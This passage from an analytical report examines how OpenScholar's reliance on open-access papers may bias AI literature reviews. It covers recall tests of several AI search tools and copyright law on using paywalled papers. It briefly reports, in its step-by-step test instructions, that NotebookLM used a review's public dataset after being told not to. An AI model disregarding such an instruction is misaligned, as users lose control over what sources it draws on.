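*An exploratory analysis of PubMed's free full-text limit on citation retrieval* (Krieger, Richter and Austin, 2008) came closer to an OpenScholar user's situation. The study compared PubMed searches on four physical therapy questions with and without the filter for free full text. The filter cut the results to 11.1% of the original number and removed systematic reviews and randomised trials, the most reliable kinds of evidence. More papers are free now, and the study didn't examine whether the lost papers would have changed any conclusions.

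Studies of other kinds of missing papers do examine whether the gaps change the answer. *The contribution of databases to the results of systematic reviews* repeated 57 meta-analyses using only the trials that could be found in two databases, Medline and BIOSIS. The result changed in 17 of them. Three of those 17 show that the number of missing trials poorly predicts how much the result changes.

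| Trials found | Effect with all trials | Effect with the trials found | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | −21.29 | −22.90 | 7% |
| 26 of 35 | −1.24 | −1.42 | 13% |
| 19 of 24 | −0.45 | −0.25 | 45% |

In the meta-analysis that lost four of its five trials, the estimated effect hardly changed, though its confidence interval more than doubled in width. The effect fell by almost half in the one that lost only five of 24. Ewald (2020) likewise found that shortened searches often gave the same or very similar estimates with slightly wider confidence intervals, but that the estimates could sometimes differ enough to matter.

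Language offers another comparison, which applies directly to OpenScholar because peS2o keeps only English text. *Do we need comprehensive literature searches?* covers 50 meta-analyses that included trials in languages other than English. These trials carried 17% of the weight on average and showed a 16% larger benefit than the English-language trials. By the error formula, leaving them out should lower the average benefit by roughly 0.17 × 16%, or 3%. Leaving them out changed the estimated benefit by less than 5% in 29 of the 50 meta-analyses. In the other 21, the benefit fell in 16 and rose in five.

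Paywalls usually remove much more than 17% of the evidence. With 55% missing, the same difference in results would produce an error of about 9%.

Leaving out unpublished trials can bias a review towards larger treatment effects. *Grey literature in meta-analyses of randomized trials of health care interventions* (Hopewell, McDonald and colleagues) found that published trials were larger and showed a greater treatment effect than trials that appeared only as conference abstracts or not at all. But leaving such trials out often makes little difference. *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles* (Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues, 2017) covered seven research projects with 187 meta-analyses. Two projects found larger effects in the published data, while in the others the unpublished data mainly made the estimates more precise.

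*Grey literature in systematic reviews* describes a smaller set of eight meta-analyses. Removing the unpublished studies made a negligible difference to four of them and a large difference to three, though none gained or lost statistical significance. The eighth, on influenza drugs, had no studies left after the removal.

On this evidence, a review of open papers will often get the average about right, but a user can't count on that for any particular question. The number of missing papers is a poor predictor of which questions the review will get wrong.

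### Why the two groups might differ

Publication fees are one possible cause. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a research agent that also reads only open papers, puts the fee for open access in *Nature* and *Cell* family journals at €9,500 to €11,390. It adds that authors from high-income countries write about 80% of articles published for a fee and warns that open collections under-represent research from poorer countries.

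This can be true even though NCSES found that authors in low-income countries have the smallest share of closed papers, because a country that publishes little will supply only a small part of any collection, however open its papers are. For many questions, the high share of Indian and Chinese papers that are closed will matter more.

A regional imbalance can affect a review's results as well as whose work it includes. Monsarrat and Vergnes found stronger effects in abstracts from Asia, Africa and South America than in those from Europe, North America and Oceania. European papers are unusually likely to be open access, so a collection of open papers could lean towards weaker effects for this reason alone. In the low-oxygen training studies, the link between country and access was associated with stronger effects instead.

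Funder mandates make publicly funded research easier to access, and some funders, including the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, also cover the publication fee (*Do authors of research funded by the Canadian Institutes of Health Research*). These mandates don't apply to a drug company that sponsors its own trial. If company trials are more often closed and report larger benefits, a review of open papers would understate how well a drug works. But companies can afford the fees, and they have a reason to make their favourable trials free. None of the comparisons above separates trials by sponsor, so we don't know whether a review of open papers would understate or overstate a drug's benefit.

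The Gulf trials don't support, as a general rule, the common worry that open journals accept weak papers because they are paid per article. Particular journals could still do this, and OpenScholar's ranking would help somewhat if those journals attract few citations.

Authors may also choose to post their stronger papers, which would make the open papers better than the closed ones. Most of the research on this idea comes from a long dispute about citations.

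### The citation advantage and OpenScholar's ranking

Many researchers believe that making a paper free brings it more citations. OpenScholar's keyword search and ranking favour highly cited papers, and Asai and colleagues started from the most-cited papers in the datastore when they generated training questions for the 8B model. If open access does increase citations, the ranking adds to the advantage open papers already have from not being behind a paywall.

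According to *On the culture of open access* (2023), the first study to report the open access citation advantage appeared in *Nature* in 2001. Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman reviewed 134 studies of the advantage in *Is the open access citation advantage real?* (2021) and judged only three to have a low risk of bias. Of those three, one found an advantage, one found none, and one found it only for some groups of papers.

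The dispute is mainly about whether free papers collect more citations because more people can read them or because authors tend to post their best work. A randomised trial removes the authors' choice by letting chance decide which papers are free. *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations* (Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues, 2008) reports such a trial of 1,619 articles in 11 physiology journals. The free articles had 89% more full-text downloads but no citation advantage after one year.

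A year is a short time for citations to accumulate. Critics also objected that the trial had no comparison group of papers that authors had posted themselves, so it could not show that self-selection explains the advantage found in other studies. *Confirmation Bias and the Open Access Advantage* (2008) lists a published reply whose title includes this objection to the trial.

Gargouri, Hajjem and colleagues (2010), in *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*, tried to remove authors' choice in another way, by comparing papers posted voluntarily with papers posted under a mandate. The citation advantage was just as large for the mandated papers, which counts against self-selection as the explanation. It was also greatest for the papers most likely to be cited anyway. They conclude that free access helps good papers most, because readers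 with access to everything choose the better papers.

The type of journal may matter more than either explanation implies. Maddi and Sapinho (2022), in *Does Open Access Really Increase Impact?*, compared about 3.5 million open articles from 2010 to 2020 with closed articles matched by year, discipline, journal impact and other characteristics. For most of the period, articles in fully open journals had up to about 20% fewer citations than closed ones. Open articles in hybrid journals had more citations than closed ones, but this advantage fell from 70% in 2016 to 9% in 2020.

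Maddi and Sapinho suggest that the fall may be due to Sci-Hub, a website that gives free access to pirated papers, because being free is no longer an advantage if people can read every paper anyway. They did not test this explanation. Their data also ended in March 2021, so the 2020 articles had little time to collect citations.

OpenScholar's use of citations therefore probably favors open articles in established subscription journals over articles in newer, fully open ones. How much this changes an answer is unknown.

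Citation counts can also bias a review in ways unrelated to paywalls. In the prejudice studies, Hanel and Haase found that papers with statistically significant results had about one standard deviation more citations than those without. The emotion studies showed no such difference. Where the difference exists, a ranking that gives weight to citations will tend to put positive findings ahead of null ones, even if every paper is free. People who search by hand have the same problem. *A systematic review of Moringa oleifera seed toxicity and safety* looked at only the first 20 results of each search and warns of citation bias for that reason.

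### When there is no average to get wrong

Most OpenScholar answers are narrative reviews, which describe a literature without calculating anything. Missing papers can do more damage in these reviews than in ones that calculate a result, because readers have no confidence interval to help them see when the evidence is thin.

False consensus is the easiest kind of damage to quantify. Suppose 40 papers address a disputed question, and 20 take each side. One side publishes mostly in open journals, so 16 of its papers are open, but only four of the other side's are. The first side's view then has 80% support in the open papers but 50% in all 40, an error of 30 percentage points. The error formula gives the same result, because *p* is 0.5, support in the closed papers is 20%, and 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3.

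A short answer can leave out one side entirely. If OpenScholar's first draft used four of the 20 open papers, chosen at random, there would be a 38% chance that all four came from the better-represented side. If the four were chosen from all 40 papers, the chance would be 5%. Using ten open papers instead of four would lower the chance from 38% to 4%, so a longer answer gives some protection.

Founding papers are especially likely to be missing because they tend to be old. The prejudice papers that Hanel and Haase checked were published on average in 1984, and 14% were free in 2017. The emotion papers were published on average in 2005, and 66% were free. An answer about how the study of contact and prejudice began would have to rely largely on what later authors wrote about the early work.

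Later accounts are not always accurate. *Vasomotor Symptoms and Their Association with Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms*, a 2026 review of research on menopause, found that secondary sources in its field often restate results wrongly. It gives this as a reason for including only papers with free full text, so that any reader could check every figure against the original. This is a good argument for open papers, and it applies to OpenScholar's citations too. But readers can check only the figures the review includes, and the review acknowledges that its search was not exhaustive.

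### Sorting questions by risk

A user rarely knows what the closed papers found, but can work out what they would have to show for the answer to change. If *T* is the smallest result that would still support the conclusion, the full result falls below *T* when

mean of closed studies < (*T* − *p* × mean of open studies) / (1 − *p*).

In the drug example, *p* is 0.45 and the open mean is 0.40. The full result would fall below zero only if the closed trials averaged below −0.33, which would mean the drug did serious harm in those trials. That is hard to believe, so the claim that the drug has some benefit is fairly safe. But if the drug is worth prescribing only when the benefit is at least 0.20, closed trials averaging below 0.04 would be enough to change the decision, and it is quite possible that they found almost no benefit.

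The following checks take a few minutes for most questions. If a costly or medical decision depends on the result, one high-risk answer is enough reason to look for the paywalled papers.

| Check | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| What does the user need? | An introduction, common methods or examples | An effect size, a recommendation or proof that nobody has studied something |
| How much of the evidence is free? | Most of it, including the largest studies | Less than half, or the largest study is paywalled |
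| Who wrote the closed papers? | The same mix of countries, funders and periods as the open ones | Mainly one country, sponsor, period or school of thought |
| Do experts disagree? | No, and independent groups have reached the same result | Yes, or every open paper comes from one group |
| How close is the decision? | Closed studies would need implausible results to change it | Modestly different results would change it |
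| Could one paper settle the matter? | No, the answer rests on a general pattern | Yes, such as a report of a rare harm or the founding paper of a theory |

By these checks, asking for the main types of migraine drug is low risk. Asking whether one of those drugs is safe in pregnancy is high risk even if 80% of the papers are free, because a single paywalled report of birth defects could change the answer.

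## Measuring what an AI review missed against a known list of papers

A user can measure how much an AI review leaves out by asking the tool a question that a published systematic review has already answered, then counting how many of the systematic review's papers the tool cites. Nobody seems to have published such a test of OpenScholar. In tests of other tools, most of the tools found fewer than half of the papers, and many of those they missed were free to read.

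### How to run the test

A systematic review makes a good benchmark because its authors search several databases by stated rules and list every paper they include. A suitable review for testing OpenScholar has no open-access filter and appeared after October 2024, when the newer datastore ends, so the datastore can't contain it. It should also include at least 50 papers, because a smaller set gives a less precise estimate of recall. If a tool finds 8 of 20 papers, its recall is 40%, but as an estimate for similar papers, that figure has a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

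The test then takes four steps.

1. Give the tool the review's question and its rules for including papers, but withhold the review, its reference list and any data its authors have released. An instruction to ignore the review may not be enough. Al Kalbani and colleagues had to discard a search by NotebookLM, a Google assistant, because it drew on the Spanish plume review's public dataset after they had told it not to.
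2. List every paper that the answer names. A total without names doesn't count, because nobody can check it.
3. Match the two lists by DOI and then by title. A preprint usually has a different DOI from the journal article, so matching by DOI alone would miss some papers that the tool found in an earlier version.
4. Record each paper's year, publisher and access status, and calculate recall for each group. Papers from after October 2024 need their own group, since OpenScholar can find them only through its live searches.

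The evaluator has to record the access status of the papers the tool found as well as those it missed. If 70% of the missed papers are paywalled, the paywall is a likely cause only when a clearly lower share of the found papers is paywalled.

### Where the papers drop out

A low score doesn't show whether the tool lacked the papers or failed to use them. Splitting recall into steps helps to separate the two:

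recall = share in the collection × share of those retrieved × share of those cited.

Suppose a review includes 100 papers. OpenScholar holds 45 of them in full, retrieves passages from 30 of those and cites 18. Recall is 45/100 × 30/45 × 18/30 = 18%. The next table shows how much improving each step would raise recall.

| Change | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% × 67% × 60% | 18% |
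| It retrieves every paper it holds | 45% × 100% × 60% | 27% |
| It cites every paper it retrieves | 45% × 67% × 100% | 30% |
| It retrieves and cites every paper it holds | 45% × 100% × 100% | 45% |
| It holds every paper in full, with no other change | 100% × 67% × 60% | 40% |

Better search can't raise recall above the full-text ceiling of 45%. In this example, adding the missing papers to the collection would help more than fixing either of the other steps alone. But if OpenScholar held 80 of the 100 papers and still cited only 18, adding the other 20 would raise recall only to about 23%.

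A user can measure the first step by looking up the listed papers in the peS2o files. Measuring the second requires a private copy of OpenScholar that records which passages it retrieves. The third is visible in the answer.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of AI models' taste in research ideas, provides a precedent for the first step: it checks its collection of papers against the reference lists of published surveys. On code generation, a collection built by following citations held far more of the surveys' references than one built by searching OpenAlex for the keyword. Much of the work a field builds on doesn't use the field's name, which is also a reason to expect OpenScholar's keyword search to miss papers.

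The share of papers a system holds in full also depends on how thoroughly it searches for them. *PARIS* (2026), which describes an AI system for writing systematic reviews, reports open full text for 56 of the 100 papers included in one review but only 29 of 123 in another. In the second review, the system looked for full text only on arXiv, and only for the 30 most-cited of the review's 60 arXiv papers. The difference between 56% and 24% is therefore weak evidence of how open the two topics are.

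The example has so far ignored papers that OpenScholar has only as abstracts. Suppose it has abstracts for 35 of the other 55 papers, retrieves 10 of them and cites 3. Total recall is 18% + 3% = 21%, and a second ceiling is 80%, the share of papers that OpenScholar could cite at all. The 18% and the 3% are worth reporting separately because abstracts leave so much out.

Even if every paper were open, a single OpenScholar answer, which starts from about ten passages, couldn't cite all 100 papers on the list. The published averages are 9.8 citations per answer with GPT-4o and 21.6 with the 8B model, so recall would be only about 10% or 22% even if every citation were to a different paper on the list. It is fairer to test a single answer against a short list of the most important papers. A user who needs the whole list could ask a separate question about each part of the topic and pool the citations.

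### The Spanish plume test

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the search test in July and August 2026. They gave five tools the same prompt, which asked for as many peer-reviewed articles as possible containing the exact phrase "Spanish plume", with evidence that the phrase appears in each one. The 102 articles on their list date from 1968 to 2023.

| Tool | Articles the tool reported | Articles it named that are on the list | Recall |
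|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 42 | 41% |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 40 | 39% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 35 | 16 | 16% |
| Claude Code | 15 | 15 | 15% |
| Claude (web interface) | 7 | 7 | 7% |
| All five together | – | 57 | 56% |

Gemini didn't name 19 of the articles it reported, so the combined total could be as high as 76. Claude Code found twice as many articles as Claude's web interface using the same model, so the language model alone doesn't explain the differences. Because Al Kalbani and colleagues did not control logins and browser settings across these five runs, the table is a poor guide to which tool is best.

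Some tools had higher recall on the articles that matter most. Eighteen of the 102 articles discuss the plume in substance, and individual tools found between 4 and 12 of them. The only essential article that every tool missed was a 1998 study of large storm systems over the UK.

The tools found recent articles much more often than older ones.

| Year of publication | Articles on the list | Found by at least one tool | Share |
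|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 1995 to 2019 | 71 | 34 | 48% |
| 2020 and later | 27 | 21 | 78% |

Much of the tools' trouble finding older articles comes from one journal, Wiley's *Weather*. It supplied 35 of the 102 articles, and the tools found only 13 of them. Wiley provides the body of *Weather* articles from before about 2005 only as scanned images, so a search can't match a phrase inside them. The tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005. In all the other journals, they found 7 of 11 articles from before 2005 (64%) and, by subtraction, 37 of 56 later ones (66%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect of one journal's format can be mistaken for a general bias against old papers.

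Recall also varied between journals from the same publisher. Among Wiley's journals, the tools found all six articles in the *International Journal of Climatology* but none of the three in the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres*.

### What changed with a library login

In a second test, Codex and Claude Code each ran the same prompt twice, first without a login and then with access to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

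| | Codex, no login | Codex, login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| Wiley (62 articles) | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Other publishers (40 articles) | 21 | 29 | 3 | 26 |
| Share of articles from before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Share of articles from 2020 and later | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Wiley's journals supplied 32 of Codex's 40 extra articles and 41 of Claude Code's 64. Wiley published 61% of the list, so Claude Code's gain was roughly proportional to Wiley's share, while Codex's was concentrated in Wiley journals. Such large gains from the same tool and the same prompt are strong evidence that access limited the search.

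Tools can also miss free articles when a publisher's website blocks them. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, so all 11 on the list were free by 2026. Claude Code found none of them before the login because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Codex, which the website didn't block, found eight. Al Kalbani and colleagues acknowledge that the login both gave the tools access to subscription articles and let them into websites that had blocked them, and that their test can't separate the two effects.

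The login also opened Web of Science, but this probably explains little of the gain. Web of Science searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and it returned 11 results for the phrase, compared with 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full text. (Google Scholar caused problems of its own when it stopped Codex with a test for human users.)

The study reports recall by publisher and year but not by whether each article was free to read, so it can't show how many of the missed articles were behind a paywall. Anyone who repeats the test could check this by looking up each of the 102 articles in Unpaywall.

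OpenScholar was not among the tools tested, so the results don't apply to it directly. It searches mainly by meaning rather than for exact phrases, and it uses text that Ai2 collected earlier. If a website blocked Ai2's collection software, its free articles would be missing from the datastore, just as paywalled ones would. OpenScholar would also have trouble finding the 84 passing mentions, because even with the full text, a passage that uses the term once may rank too low to be passed to the model. A more ordinary question, such as what causes these storms, would depend less on those articles.

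The study also covers only one topic in one field. Each tool ran each task once, so the researchers didn't measure how much the results would change on a second run.

The study also measured the last step of the breakdown, from having a paper to citing it. Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM each received all 102 articles as PDFs and wrote a synthesis of them.

| Tool | Articles cited, of 102 | Substantial articles cited, of 18 |
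|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79 | 18 |
| NotebookLM | 41 | 16 |
| Codex | 27 | 13 |

Even when Codex had no articles left to find, it cited only about a quarter of them. That was partly good judgement, since most of them barely discuss the plume, but it also left out five of the 18 that do. Four of those five date from 2020 or later. Codex's search without a login had favoured recent articles, so its search and its choice of citations were biased in opposite directions.

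Users can't rely on the tools to identify important papers, either. When classifying the 102 articles, all three recognised the 18 substantial ones, but they also labelled between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial.

### Whether AI reviews have a "missing middle"

Two writing scholars, Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine, have described a particular pattern of omissions. Their opinion essay is the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026). As Al Kalbani and colleagues summarise it, AI-written reviews cite a few foundational works from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, with little in between. Poe and Dryer attribute this "missing middle" to publishers' paywalls. According to Academica's *Gen AI’s production of “missing-middle” literature reviews harms research*, they argue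 that a review with this gap can't show how a field developed, so it is a weak basis for new research. (The librarian Aaron Tay uses the same phrase for something else, the ordinary narrative reviews that librarians tend to overlook when they judge AI search tools.)

The Spanish plume results support half of this pattern. The tools found recent articles more often than those from 1995 to 2019. With a login, Codex found nearly the same share of articles from before 2000 as from 2020 onwards, as expected if access were the cause. But there is little sign that the tools found the oldest articles more often than those from the middle period. Codex found none of the four from before 1995 without a login, and the five tools together found two. Four articles are too few to settle the question, and the scanned pages of *Weather* show that something other than a paywall can produce a similar gap.

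*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), which describes an experiment with such reviews, gives a broader explanation. It says that AI-generated reviews rely entirely on papers accessible online, which tends to exclude books, book chapters and older work. It also says that the recent papers they favour often contain more commentary than substance.

OpenScholar's omissions probably differ from those of other AI reviews, because its datastore lacks both the oldest and the newest work. An answer written today could therefore miss the cluster of recent papers that Poe and Dryer see in those reviews.

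### Papers that Elicit missed although they were free

Elicit is more comparable to OpenScholar than the coding agents are because it searches Semantic Scholar, the index that also supplies OpenScholar with abstracts. In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested Elicit's paid version on four health reviews in February and March 2025. Elicit first selected the 500 papers whose titles and abstracts seemed most relevant, then screened them against criteria that Lau and Golder had adjusted for each review. For each missed paper, they recorded the step at which Elicit had lost it.

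| Review topic | Papers in the review | Not in Semantic Scholar | In the index but not retrieved | Retrieved but screened out | Kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 5 | 26 | 11 | 14 | 25% |
| Physical activity programmes | 50 | 5 | 22 | 11 | 12 | 24% |
| Fertility treatment | 48 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 32 | 67% |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 0 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 29% |
| All four | 195 | 15 | 76 | 34 | 70 | 36% |

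These counts fit the three-step formula, with screening in place of citing:

recall = 180/195 × 104/180 × 70/104 = 92% × 58% × 67% = 36%.

Elicit's index held almost all of the papers, so most of the papers it missed were missed by its search. Of the 76 papers that were in the index but not retrieved, 51 were open access. Lau and Golder conclude that the search is a more likely cause of the low recall than a lack of access. Their numbers support this, as does Elicit's design, since a tool that selects papers by title and abstract doesn't need the full text to find them.

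The evidence is less clear for individual topics. Among the papers that were in the index but that Elicit didn't retrieve, all 22 on physical activity were open access, but only 7 of the 21 on breast reconstruction were. Lau and Golder don't report what share of the papers Elicit found were open access, so we can't tell whether closed papers on breast reconstruction were harder to find or just more common.

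Elicit may have rejected some eligible papers because their abstracts left out information. Its reasons included unreported outcomes, uncertainty about the patients' ages and doubt that a study took place in the UK. The full text might have supplied some of the missing details.

Lau and Golder's own average for recall is slightly higher, at 39.5%, because they include 11 eligible papers that Elicit found and the original reviews had missed. Several of these weren't in the main medical databases. Because a published review can miss eligible papers, anyone who runs the test should check the tool's extra papers before counting them as errors. Lau and Golder calculate that the original searches found between 91% and 98% of the eligible papers, and they cite 90% as the minimum for a systematic review.

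Lau and Golder describe an earlier test, from April 2023, in which Elicit identified only 3 of the 17 studies in another review. Elicit may have improved between the two tests, but differences between topics could also explain the gap. Elicit may also have improved since the later test.

Recall can vary widely by topic even when access to papers is not a factor. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) tested AI-written PubMed searches against 81 systematic reviews, counting only the papers in each review that PubMed indexes. Average recall was 62%, but 35 of the searches found every paper and 18 found none. With a better prompt for identifying the parts of each question, such as the patients and the treatment, average recall rose to 87% and only three searches found none. A user who tests one topic could easily get a result far from typical.

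Newer and more elaborate tools have also had low recall. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven deep research agents, which used OpenAI's o3 model, found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in published surveys. In a retest, three newer agents found at most 25%. They improved mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision. In *ScholarQuest* (2026), none of three search agents found a relevant paper for 20 of the 1,111 questions. Each agent had examined hundreds of candidates for these questions but was looking in the wrong places. Tay, in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search*, says that AI tools still struggle to find all of the relevant literature, and considers this one reason they have difficulty writing the most important kinds of review article.

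### The nearest tests of OpenScholar and Asta

Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a recall test of OpenScholar in *DeepScholar-Bench*. For each of 63 computer science papers from April to June 2025, they gave every system the abstract and asked it to write the related-work section. A language model labelled the references in the human-written section as important or replaceable. "Reference coverage" is the share of the important references that the system also cited.

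| System | Important references cited | Relevance of its sources | Essential facts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar, using Llama 4 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepResearcher, using Llama 4 | 4.7% | 38.5% | 23.0% |
| Search agent, using o3 | 16.5% | 61.0% | 34.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 18.7% | 62.9% | 39.2% |

OpenScholar's score of 0.8% probably greatly underestimates its recall. Patel and colleagues counted a source only if the answer contained a valid link to arXiv, and OpenScholar may often have cited papers from its datastore without one. The other columns also suggest that the score is too low, since OpenScholar covered more of the essential facts than DeepResearcher, an open-source rival, while its sources scored almost zero for relevance. However, Llama 4, a model from Meta, could have supplied some of those facts from its training. OpenScholar wasn't running on its own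 8B model, and its datastore ended about six months before the first test paper appeared.

The test also provides very little evidence about paywalls. The researchers limited every system's web search to arXiv, where all papers are free, and more than 63% of the references in the human-written sections were there. The best system still cited fewer than a fifth of the important references.

Patel and colleagues then gave their own system, DeepScholar-ref, all of the important references so that it didn't have to search for them. The best version covered 53% of the essential facts, up from 31% when it searched arXiv itself. A review can therefore have every important paper and still leave out almost half of what an expert would include, which a count of cited papers wouldn't show.

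There also seems to be no published recall figure for Asta measured against a systematic review. *AstaBench* includes a frozen copy of Asta's paper-finding tool, but the copy uses different indexes and a different set of papers from the public version, so a score for it may not apply to the public version. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) examines which papers Asta cites, but citation data can't show which relevant papers it missed.

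The same study describes another way a paywalled paper can enter an answer. Asta can cite a passage it quotes or the abstract of a paper mentioned in that passage. If an open article discusses a paywalled trial, Asta may cite the trial from its abstract alone. Someone testing Asta should therefore note whether each citation rests on the paper's own text or only on its abstract.

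## Ways to bring in paywalled papers, and what law and licences allow

A reader who finds gaps in an OpenScholar answer can usually fill them legally by searching an ordinary database, getting the most important paywalled papers through a library and revising the answer by hand. Having software read those papers may not be legal, depending on the country, the library's contract with the publisher and what the software does with the text.

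### Why the open datastore leaves paywalled text out

Ai2 lets anyone download OpenScholar's datastore. If it held the full text of paywalled papers, Ai2 would be giving away articles that publishers sell, and it is hard to see what legal defence would cover that.

A developer who kept the collection private would avoid this problem but would still be copying, both by storing the papers and by giving passages to the model. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the US Copyright Office concluded that this copying may be "prima facie" infringement, so the developer would need a defence such as fair use. The answer can also infringe if its wording is too close to the paper's. Reporting a finding in new words is much safer, because copyright protects how a paper is written, not the facts in it.

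Training raises a different question from retrieval, because a trained model can write answers without looking up the papers it learned from. A court could therefore allow a company to train on a set of papers but forbid it to retrieve passages from them.

A university's subscription contract may limit automated downloading or ban putting articles into AI tools, even where copyright law would allow it. A publisher that notices mass downloading can suspend access for the whole university, so a researcher should ask the library before downloading in bulk.

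The law is somewhat unclear even for open papers. Kochetkov (2025) argues that the rules in the United States, China, the EU and the UK have significant gaps on using both copyrighted works and open science outputs to train AI.

### Fair use in the United States

Fair use lets people copy a work without permission for some purposes. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.

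In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books when they trained AI models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that both judges ruled only on the evidence in front of them. The judge in the Meta case said that copying of this kind will often be illegal. The judge in the Anthropic case considered training separately from the pirated books the company kept in a central library, and Anthropic later settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, US courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

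The dispute over Anthropic's library is more relevant to OpenScholar than the rulings on training, because a datastore is also a lasting collection of copies. A developer that obtained its papers lawfully would probably be in a stronger position than one that used pirated copies, but neither ruling was about retrieval.

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on AI training. It held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS, a legal search company, had not made fair use of material from its competitor Westlaw (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS's search engine answered legal questions with passages from about ten million court opinions, which have no copyright. To train it, contractors wrote about 25,000 practice questions with sample answers, and they based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes, short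 summaries of the legal points in an opinion. The case concerned 2,243 of those headnotes.

ROSS used the headnotes to train its search engine and never showed them to users. The ruling therefore doesn't decide whether a search engine may retrieve protected text, as OpenScholar would if it used paywalled papers. Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's system was not generative AI, because it only returned existing passages.

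The court's reasoning could still matter for tools like OpenScholar. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reviews it factor by factor. ROSS argued that using headnotes in training was different from showing them to lawyers. The court looked at the final purpose, which in both cases was to help people find relevant law, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS had taken only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work. The effect on the market counted heavily against ROSS because it wanted to replace Westlaw.

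The court contrasted ROSS with Google Books, which scanned whole libraries to build a search tool that could lead readers to buy the books. Asai's proposal for paywalled papers, which would restrict verbatim copying and link to the publisher's site, is closer to Google Books than to ROSS. But a good literature review can save someone from reading the original papers, and publishers now sell AI tools of their own. A publisher could use both facts to argue that OpenScholar was harming its market.

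Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. Merger could matter for scientific papers because there are only so many ways to state a result. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to come up almost immediately in pending AI cases.

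The law on retrieval is less developed, and some early signs are unfavourable for developers. According to Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*, the Copyright Office considers retrieval less likely to be transformative than training when the aim is to summarise or abridge copyrighted works. OpenScholar does something close to this. However, the Office's view doesn't bind the courts.

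The AI company Cohere has a system that retrieves articles and can produce what news publishers call "substitutive summaries". In November 2025, a court refused to dismiss the publishers' claim over these summaries, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025). The ruling lets the publishers try to prove their case but does not decide it. Tech Policy Press' *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* counts three cases in which courts had ruled on requests to dismiss such claims, with mixed results. As of early 2026, no court had decided whether an AI summary that resembles its source can be fair use.

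### Text mining in the EU and the UK

Copyright statutes in the EU and the UK include exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. These exceptions give researchers more certainty about making copies than fair use does, but they don't clearly cover everything a system like OpenScholar does.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, one for scientific research and one for everyone else. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, copy works to mine them for research if they have lawful access, for example through a subscription. They may keep the copies securely to verify their results, and publishers can't enforce contract terms that forbid the mining. Article 4 lets companies and individuals mine works they can lawfully access, but publishers can opt out, and many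 academic publishers have.

In the UK, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 lets anyone with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. As with Article 3, a contract can't remove this right. The researcher may not pass the copies to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. Uploading a subscribed article to an AI company's servers might count as passing it on, so analysing it on the university's own computers is safer.

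A European university could therefore make a good case for running a private copy of OpenScholar on the papers it subscribes to. It would have to argue that finding and summarising passages counts as mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information, but it dates from 2019, before such tools were common. The EU and UK exceptions would not let the university publish the collection.

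| Use of a paywalled paper | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the full text for download | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| Keeping a private copy to search | Fair use possible but undecided | Arguably allowed for research organisations; others depend on opt-outs | Arguably allowed for non-commercial research |
| Quoting or closely paraphrasing it in an answer | Undecided, with mixed early rulings | Not covered by the mining exceptions; short quotations may be allowed | Same as the EU |
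| Reporting its findings in new words | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Generally allowed |
| Training a model on it | Depends on the case | The mining exceptions probably apply, subject to opt-outs | Non-commercial research only |

### Comparing the remedies

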